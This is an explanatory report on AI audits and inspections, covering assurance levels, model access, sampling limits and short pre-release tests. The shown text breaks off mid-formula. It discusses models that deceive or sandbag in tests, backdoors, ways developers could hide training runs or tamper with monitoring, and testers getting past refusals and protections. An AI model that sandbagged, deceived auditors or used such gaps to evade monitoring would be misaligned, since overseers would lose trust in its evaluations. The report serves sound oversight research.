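# What audits, site visits and inspections of AI can establish, and what they can miss

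## What assurance means and why it depends on access

In an AI audit, people from outside a company examine an AI system it builds, or the company itself. The examiners may test a model before its release, read internal documents, interview staff, or visit an office or a data centre. They then report to people who cannot look for themselves, such as customers, insurers and governments. Assurance is the justified confidence that those people get from the report. The leading developers keep private most of what an examiner would want to see, so the examiner usually needs the developer's consent.

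*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a clean audit result. After three weeks of testing through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". What does this finding give a reader reason to believe?

Competent people spent three weeks trying to get serious attack help from the version of the model that the developer connected them to, and did not get it reliably. This establishes something, but less than it first seems to. A more skilled team might have succeeded. Customers may receive a different version, or the developer may have a stronger model in-house that no outsider has had access to. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit this short cannot detect undisclosed systems or any intentional concealment.

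A clean result should reassure a reader more when the test was more likely to find the fault if it existed. As a made-up example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and the test never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 2% if the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, but only to about 15% if it catches three in ten. Access matters because it largely determines this catch rate, and the party being examined largely decides how much access to give.

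### Checks that need permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking whether a country is violating an AI treaty, through forbidden training runs or data centres, into three groups. Five of the methods need no consent from the suspected country: satellite and infrared images, reports from insiders, and data on electricity, customs and finance. The security literature calls these national technical means. Two more rely on chips that would report their location or flag forbidden use, and these need an agreement that binds the chip makers. The remaining three are access-dependent, meaning the suspected country has to let inspectors in.

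At a data centre, inspectors would compare the identifiers on the chips with a declared inventory and check that total computing power stays under the agreed limit. At a chip factory, they could count the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to estimate the most the factory could produce. At an AI developer, they would read code, interview staff, and check that the company ran the evaluations and built the safeguards it had promised.

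Wasil and colleagues write about treaties between states, but the definition also applies to a company that signs a contract with a testing firm. The categories overlap more than the list suggests. They add that a data-centre visit will probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips keep activity logs, so the inspector also depends on hardware rules. Relying on insiders is classed as a method that needs no access, but a state can cut its employees off from the outside, and the suggested fix, regular in-person interviews, does need access.

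In their judgement, access can give a checking regime "a great deal of robustness". But it depends on permission from the party with the most to hide, which can limit access. For example, it might allow inspectors to see enough to rule out one forbidden run, but not what the computers are doing instead. For each inspection, they name kinds of concealment that could defeat it. A data centre might hold hidden hardware or altered logs, and a chip factory might have hidden capacity. A developer might hide code, or finish the work inside an organisation that never registered as a developer. This last case is especially difficult because even a flawless inspection of the registered company could miss the relevant work.

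### Error, deception and omission

What a developer shows an auditor can be wrong because of a mistake or a lie. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, calls both "misstatements" and includes omissions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, separates the two by intent in its fraud standard, *AS 2401*. An error is a false or incomplete statement made without meaning to mislead, while deception is deliberate and can be a statement, an omission or staging.

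People can deceive without plotting to. The PCAOB notes that managers can justify a misstatement to themselves, for instance as a temporary one that they expect to correct when results improve. Similarly, an AI developer could describe a safeguard as working because they expect it to work by launch. Auditors also cannot always tell deception from error. A missing contract may be a sign of fraud, or somebody may have misfiled it.

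Correctness, meaning whether what the developer declared or showed is true, is different from completeness, meaning whether it declared or showed everything it should have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, words its clean results differently depending on whether they cover both. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61 others it could vouch only for the material they had declared, even though they too had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and more places to visit. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that the broader wording also means inspectors found no sign of undeclared material or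 activities. The narrower result is also clean, but it does not cover what a state left out, which is how Iraq could pass inspections before 1991 while running an undeclared nuclear programme.

If a company's list of its models omits an old test version, the list looks the same whether the company forgot that version on some server or left it off on purpose.

An AI model can also mislead the auditor itself. Brundage and colleagues expect the risks from intentionally deceptive outputs and from strategic underperformance in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, to grow as systems become more capable. An auditor can worry about this without settling whether a model has intentions as a person does. When a developer is dishonest, the auditor needs evidence that the developer does not control. But a deceptive model may also have fooled an honest developer, who then makes false statements about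 it by mistake and has reason to help the auditor look inside the model.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of wrongly giving a clean opinion to an acceptably low level, then give a positive opinion. For limited assurance, they run fewer tests or draw smaller samples, accept a higher risk, and report only that they found nothing wrong. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, provides model wording for both. For reasonable assurance, auditors write that "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated". For limited assurance, they write that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter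 to the reader. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error, because no audit can provide absolute assurance.

The cyberattack finding is stated in the negative form. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and call the lowest "limited". At that level, auditors rely heavily on representations, which are formal statements by the company that the auditors accept without independent proof.

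Much of the strength of a negative conclusion depends on the earlier checks and records behind it, and AI has less of this backing than finance. The ICAEW guide gives the example of a half-year review of a listed company's accounts. A few questions and comparisons are enough because the same auditor has recently done a full annual audit and the company keeps double-entry books, in which many mistakes show up as figures that don't match. A company's carbon footprint, which one employee may have worked out on a spreadsheet, has no such backing. A developer's safety claims look much more like the carbon footprint, since there is no second set of records that a statement about what a model can do has to match, and outside auditing of such statements is new.

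Neither grade of assurance rules out fraud. The PCAOB warns that a procedure that works well for finding errors may fail to detect fraud. For example, comparing two records of the same thing usually reveals an honest mistake in one, because nobody has altered the other to match. But someone committing fraud can alter both records, or get a colleague to repeat the same false explanation. Auditors also rarely authenticate documents, so they are likely to accept a good forgery as evidence.

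Where auditors see a risk of fraud, they therefore change when and where they look. They turn up unannounced to count stock, or count it at every site on the same day. They check what is inside the boxes and question customers and suppliers directly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards more than 130 jurisdictions use, has strengthened its fraud standard along these lines for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Its fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), lists changes including unpredictable procedures and a duty to design tests that are not biased towards confirming what managers assert.

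Auditors can't easily make surprise visits if they have to ask before each one, so a contract or law has to grant unannounced visits in advance. They also have fewer third parties who can confirm what a developer tells them. The closest equivalent to a customer who confirms a debt in a financial audit may be a chip supplier or cloud company that knows how much computing power the developer bought.

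### Degrees of access to a model

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, much as a paying customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or of the records around them. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal computation and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. These terms come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers the material around a model: source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

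Usage varies, most of all for "grey", so two auditors could both report grey-box access and have seen entirely different things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a limited view of the computation, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and records of actions held by a company that runs somebody else's model, with no view of the model's internals.

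*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. That seems right, but the paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. The results are faithful for the version and settings tested, provided the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test cases can also change the model's outputs on just those cases without fixing the flaw.

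Their larger complaint is that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Testers have to guess which ones are worth trying, and they tend to miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal computation to search for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. Without some such access, a weak test score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have asked badly, or a filter in front of the model may have blocked the answer.

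White-box access does not by itself let an auditor assess the developer's methods or training data, which requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. An auditor who has every weight of one model still cannot tell from them whether the developer has a second model. Deeper access mostly improves a check on correctness, while completeness depends more on scope, meaning the range of systems, records, people and time that the check may cover.

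### What a random sample can find

Auditors can seldom read every log or transcript, so they draw a sample. Say that a share *f* of the items on a list is faulty and the auditor draws *n* items at random. One draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* draws miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the items on a list are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 0.1% are faulty, that chance falls to about 26%, and the auditor needs to sample roughly 3,000 items to get back to 95%. These figures assume a particular fault rate, so an auditor who finds no faults in the sample can't conclude that the list has a 95% chance of being clean.

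The formula holds only if items are drawn randomly and independently, and the auditor recognises a fault when they see one. The selection isn't random if the developer picks the items, or if some items could never be selected. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires a method that gives every unit a chance of selection.

It is harder to notice when sampled records aren't independent. Suppose a system logs 100 records a day for 100 days, and 1% of the records are faulty, all on the same day. An auditor who reads every record from three randomly chosen days has read 300 records, but has only a 3% chance of having seen a faulty one.

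The assumption that an auditor will recognize a faulty item may be the weakest one for AI, because experts can disagree about whether a given transcript shows anything wrong. If the auditor spots only half of the faulty items they examine, the 95% falls to about 78%.

Even when all three conditions hold, sampling is better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single well-placed lie. If only one record among 100,000 is damning, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

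If the faulty items were never on the list, a bigger sample does not help. The *f* in the formula is the faulty share of the list, and when *f* = 0 the chance of finding a faulty item is zero for every *n*. Accountants face the same problem with receivables, the money that customers owe a company. The PCAOB cautions that auditors cannot rely on confirming recorded receivables to reveal unrecorded ones. A second list from another source helps. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking where all of a developer's computing power went and looking for use that no declared model explains. They also call it technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to keep taking the developer's figures on trust.

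## A proposed scale of four assurance levels for AI audits

The three-week cyberattack test is an example of AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. The levels run up to AAL-4 and grade how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, whether it is good or bad, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues give only favourable example conclusions because they expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

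Under the proposal, auditors would judge the company as a whole by examining its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. At higher levels, auditors would spend longer, see more of all this and take less on trust. AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly catch errors, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 also aim to detect deception by the developer.

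### What each level involves

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; written representations | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | The developer's statements are true |
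| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | The samples are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor |
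| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
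| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion that the designers did not foresee; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The designers foresaw the workable ways to cheat |

Suppose a developer has a rule that no model goes on sale until staff have tested whether it can help make biological weapons, but the developer skipped this test for one release.

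An AAL-1 auditor reads the rule, interviews a few key people about who reports to whom, and runs private tests on the model through an API. If the model gives dangerous help under standard questioning, the auditor will probably find out. If it doesn't, the auditor is unlikely to discover that the developer skipped its own test, because auditors at this level largely accept a written statement that staff followed the rule. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit, but they include it because it gives readers more information than the developer's own assessment would. They also warn that the conclusions go out of date quickly and apply to little beyond the one system.

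At AAL-2, the auditor asks for the release checklist and the decision records, then reruns a sample of the developer's tests to check that the results match. In the example conclusion for this level, the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule "for this deployment". That conclusion doesn't cover other deployments. The auditor should notice that records are missing if the skipped test belongs to this release, but probably won't if it belongs to a release outside the sample.

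AAL-2 auditors also use their partial view of a model's internals to look for sandbagging, so the scale begins to address deception by the model one level before it seriously addresses deception by the developer. AAL-2 still covers some deception by the developer, because auditors at that level should also catch cherry-picked test results, and a developer can cherry-pick on purpose.

At AAL-3, the auditor reviews training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and so would see anyone releasing a model without the biological test. Every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Software monitors changes in the models' behaviour and in the use of computing power, and the certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit.

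The example conclusion for AAL-3 begins, "We have continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments". It adds that the compute records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size, so a reader would still know little about smaller runs. The auditor also depends on the monitoring software, and may believe a false record if the developer has tampered with the software to make a skipped test appear completed. Brundage and colleagues say that a reader who thinks the company would use any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

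AAL-4 is for that reader. The chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they have run, and any later change to the logs can be detected. Several independently chosen teams inspect the sites without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Other specialists attack the verification tools to find weaknesses, and employees can earn a reward for reporting computing power the company has not accounted for. To hide the skipped test, the developer would have to evade all of these safeguards at once.

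"Very high assurance" has no settled meaning in auditing. Brundage and colleagues add the term to connect auditing with arms control, for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Their example conclusion is that hardware evidence and cryptographic logs confirm that a party kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". They do not claim that AAL-4 is absolute, and somebody could still invent a way to cheat that no designer had thought of.

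### True findings that mislead about the whole

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole. This can happen without anyone lying, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to examine, and the risk may be somewhere else.

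**Portfolio blindness** is auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions for single customers. Suppose an auditor finds that a public chatbot is well controlled, while the company's engineers use an internal version that has fewer filters and permission to change live software. The finding is true, but a reader can't use it to judge the riskier internal version.

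**Configuration drift** happens when the product changes after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March that cannot browse the web, and in April the company connects it to a browser and loosens a filter. The March report is still correct about the model's weights, which have not changed, but customers now have a different system. Companies can also send requests to another model only for some users or at certain times of day, which makes the change harder to notice.

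AAL-2 offers partial protection against this, because auditors compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model customers use. Brundage and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet fully understand the limits of such methods. Researchers have also done little work on whether these methods can detect changes to the instructions or filters around a model, rather than to the model itself.

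A third error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to write a complete piece of malicious software in a chat, but produce it when a program splits the job into steps that look harmless. An auditor who tests only the model could also overstate the danger, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the company has surrounded it with strong controls.

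The fourth is **boundary mismatch**, where a company protects its product well but its internal systems badly. It might check every customer's identity, limit the number of requests and watch for abuse, but keep the model's weights on a server that many employees can reach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

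All four can arise honestly, but a dishonest developer could also cause them by steering the auditor towards the best-run part of the company. The developer could do this without making a false statement, so an auditor who checked only whether statements were correct would find nothing wrong.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the assumptions that must hold for the part examined to represent the company. In the chatbot example, the list would include the assumption that no internal version has weaker controls, so a reader could at least ask whether that is true.

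Widening the audit to the whole company reduces these errors, but auditors still can't be sure they have seen everything. Some of the most serious events are small and leave few traces, such as someone switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting could help expose a large secret training run, but copying a file uses hardly any computing power. To detect copying, auditors would depend more on security records or an employee reporting it, which is why the proposal includes rewards for whistleblowers.

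### Costs and readiness dates

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost about $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For AAL-3 or AAL-4, they expect several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. Automation might lower the costs, but higher stakes could justify spending more on computing power for the audit.

The levels differ in both cost and the kind of assurance they provide. If an AAL-3 engagement cost $4 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a three-year engagement would cost $12 million, enough to pay for 20 to 40 AAL-1 audits. Those audits could cover more models, but together they would not provide AAL-3 assurance, because in each one the auditor would largely take the developer's word.

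A shortage of qualified auditors may limit AI audits more than money does. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge an AI auditor needs, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage told Kahn that audit teams could mix people from accounting firms, security testing companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities.

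The readiness dates, published in January 2026, were:

- **AAL-1:** achievable at once, with early pilots already complete.
- **AAL-2:** early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.
- **AAL-3:** uncertain, possibly early 2027 if significant investment began soon.
- **AAL-4:** uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition.

The first date is easy to accept, because Kahn describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside tests that AI companies already commission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

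By October 2026, the date for AAL-2 had passed, but at least one of its conditions had not been met. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators were working without a uniform set of rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed one law in September on standards for the organisations that employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. But a group of experts still had until November to recommend whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

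A developer and an auditor could still have used a private contract to carry out an audit that fits the description of AAL-2. But without common methods, outsiders would struggle to tell whether two audits labeled AAL-2 involved similar work.

AAL-3 is harder to judge. Some companies began hosting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, and Brundage and colleagues list auditors who work inside a company as a "low-tech" way to monitor it continuously. The technical tools needed more development. In January, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. One tool for testing a model without revealing either side's secrets had worked in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

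Even if the early-2027 date holds, it can only be a starting date for an AAL-3 engagement, which takes several years to complete.

### A second scale with similar labels

In the same month, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, for tests in which outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. These levels describe what the testers received, while an AAL describes how much confidence the auditor has in a conclusion about a company.

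Each access level sets how testers can use the model, what information they get about it, and how much time they have. At AL1, testers have black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without safety training. They can read the model's written reasoning, turn off its filters and see a basic description of its training data. AL2 adds grey-box tools, such as fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible next words, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. The minimum time is 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3.

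The levels follow the wording of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide for developers on complying with the EU's AI law. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't specify what this means in practice. The paper matches AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, so "best practice" is, confusingly, the lowest of the three.

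These levels partly reflect what companies have been willing to give outside testers. For example, AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, because no leading developer appears to have shared more. AL2 is therefore a reasonable description of the best current practice, but testers may need more than it includes. The paper also acknowledges that it relied on public information about access, and that people can reasonably disagree about what the code requires.

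**The numbers in the two schemes do not correspond.** An AAL-1 auditor can see logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts logits as grey-box access, which puts them above AL1. A three-week test is long enough for AAL-1, but its 15 business days are too few for AL1.

The two scales differ most at the third level. A team that spends five weeks with white-box access to one model and all the internal reports about it could have AL3 access and still fall far short of AAL-3, because it has not examined the company's other models or monitored anything over several years. The developer may also have paid for the work. A reader who sees "level 3" in a report needs to know which scale the writer means.

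The abbreviation AAL adds to the confusion because it already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level in computer security. Brundage and colleagues also found late in their work that someone else had used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning.

### How much weight the levels can bear

The entries under "can detect" and "can miss" are expert judgements. Brundage and colleagues give no measurements of how often audits at any level catch problems, and for AAL-3 and AAL-4 they were predicting the results of audits that did not yet exist.

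AAL-3 should detect "most" concealment, but that could mean 55% or 95%, so readers can't tell how much a clean result should reduce their suspicion. If a reader starts with a 20% suspicion of serious concealment, a clean result from an audit that never raises false alarms would lower it to about 10% if the audit detects 55% of concealment, and to about 1% if it detects 95%.

Researchers could measure some of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These checks would expose careless or inconsistent work, although two teams with the same blind spot would agree on the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want independent teams to try to fool the monitoring tools. A more direct method is to plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors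 find it, as one experiment has done.

Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that the work "provides only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. Questions still to be settled include when companies should tell auditors about their training processes and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit, to promote such audits, so he has an interest in their success. However, he told Kahn that AVERI does not intend to become an auditing firm, and Brundage mentions only pilot projects.

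Another weakness is that each level combines access, time, independence and method under one label, though an audit can be strong on one and weak on another. A team might have white-box access for only three weeks, or spend a year inside a company with access to very little. Neither audit fits the scale, and a developer could be tempted to advertise the level that matches the audit's most impressive feature.

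The proposed scale requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit only at AAL-3 and above, while AAL-1 mainly asks auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. But an auditor who hopes for repeat business may be as tempted to soften the findings of a three-week test as those of a three-year investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on the new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. A regulator could require independent payment for short tests too, which seems a good idea whatever assurance level the tests reach.

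*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* handles part of this problem better. It treats model access, information and time separately before combining them into levels, and it notes that more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A tester with black-box access could read all the training data and still have great difficulty finding a backdoor. Auditors using the AAL scale could similarly report each component alongside the overall level.

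Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluation results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several systems acting together, because more things can vary. The AAL scale also widens the scope of an audit, towards the whole company. Brundage and colleagues are right that a narrow audit can miss the main risk, but by Reuel's reasoning a broader audit may also be harder to do well. More access and time should help, but nobody has shown that they would offset the extra difficulty.

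Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. An auditor at a higher assurance level can try more settings and compare them with real use, but still has to guess which differences matter.

Longer audits also give a model more time to change while it is being tested. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even within 20 business days, a model can change so much that the version tested is no longer close to the one released. An AAL-2 audit takes months. Its auditors check that they are testing what customers use, but if the model has changed, they may have to redo parts of the work.

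Brundage and colleagues still have good reasons for proposing levels. Financial auditing suffers from an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Stating an AI audit's level and assumptions could make a similar misunderstanding less likely. Levels also let people match the cost of an audit to its purpose. A business choosing a chatbot may be content with AAL-1, but a government relying on a rival's promise would need a higher level. A single standard would be either too weak for the government or needlessly expensive for the business.

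For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading-edge AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest roughly defining the most advanced developers as companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best available.

Without assurance levels, promises of outside auditing can be vague. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document that, according to NPR, included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by giving an auditor three weeks to run tests through an API, or several years of access to everything the company does.

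## Short tests of a model before its release

The outside tests that AI companies already commission are close to AAL-1, the lowest level of the proposed scale. Shortly before a release, the developer lets an outside group send the model questions and tasks for a few days or weeks. Some of these groups are nonprofits, such as METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Others are government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

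### From first access to published report

The testers first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, which covers most test results, and testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI offers every group compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says this never depends on the findings. Some groups decline compensation, including METR, which accepts free access and usage but takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

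The clearest record of how a short pre-release test proceeds is the dated log METR published of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. On 4 November 2025, METR got an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. The next day it got access that also showed the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and sent OpenAI a list of questions. It received a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answers to the most important questions on 10 November. On 11 November, METR learned that the newer checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

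Apart from some results that METR labels as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in its report dates from after the bug warning. Those later results therefore come from a much shorter period of testing than the two weeks METR describes.

In answer to METR's questions, OpenAI stated, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

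Testers often ask for a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public will get. A "railfree" or "helpful-only" version has no filters around it and has not learned to refuse requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a task that involved getting past the screening that companies use when customers order synthetic DNA. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score. Testing only the launch version would not have shown what the model could do if somebody got around the refusal.

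At the end, the developer reviews the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns against treating its work as "robust formal oversight". Readers can't easily tell whether any developer has used such a right, because they see only the reports that were published.

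### How long testers get

The durations below, except the one in the last row, come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen. An AI model compiled this list from public documents, and a person spot-checked it. It includes only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so these tests may not be typical.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
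| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

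NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing groups have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that tests models, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the tight schedules on the companies' bargaining power, since a group that refuses the terms gets no access.

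Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, partly refused to do a short test of Claude Opus 4.6. It received two checkpoints of the model in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. That seems the right decision, because readers could easily have mistaken a clean result from limited testing for the result of a thorough assessment.

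### What a success or a failure proves

If a model completes a dangerous task under fair conditions, it can do that task, however short the test was. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone else may succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more patience. Casper and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the tester sees only from outside.

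Random sampling doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker doesn't choose questions at random and may need only one that works.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how easily a competent team can stop testing too soon. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, and that CAISI later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws, but at first judged that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

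If CAISI had run out of time after its first judgement, it could have reported in good faith that nobody could exploit the flaws. The details come from OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to OpenAI's account.

Testers can make a failure more informative by reporting how hard they tried, as well as whether the safeguards held. From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI repaired them. Towards the end, the team could still find universal attacks, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably have got a normal account banned.

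### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also cannot always tell whether a model's success is real. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could not determine which of the model's successes were real.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Its staff give a model more than 100 software tasks, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's results. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

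*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

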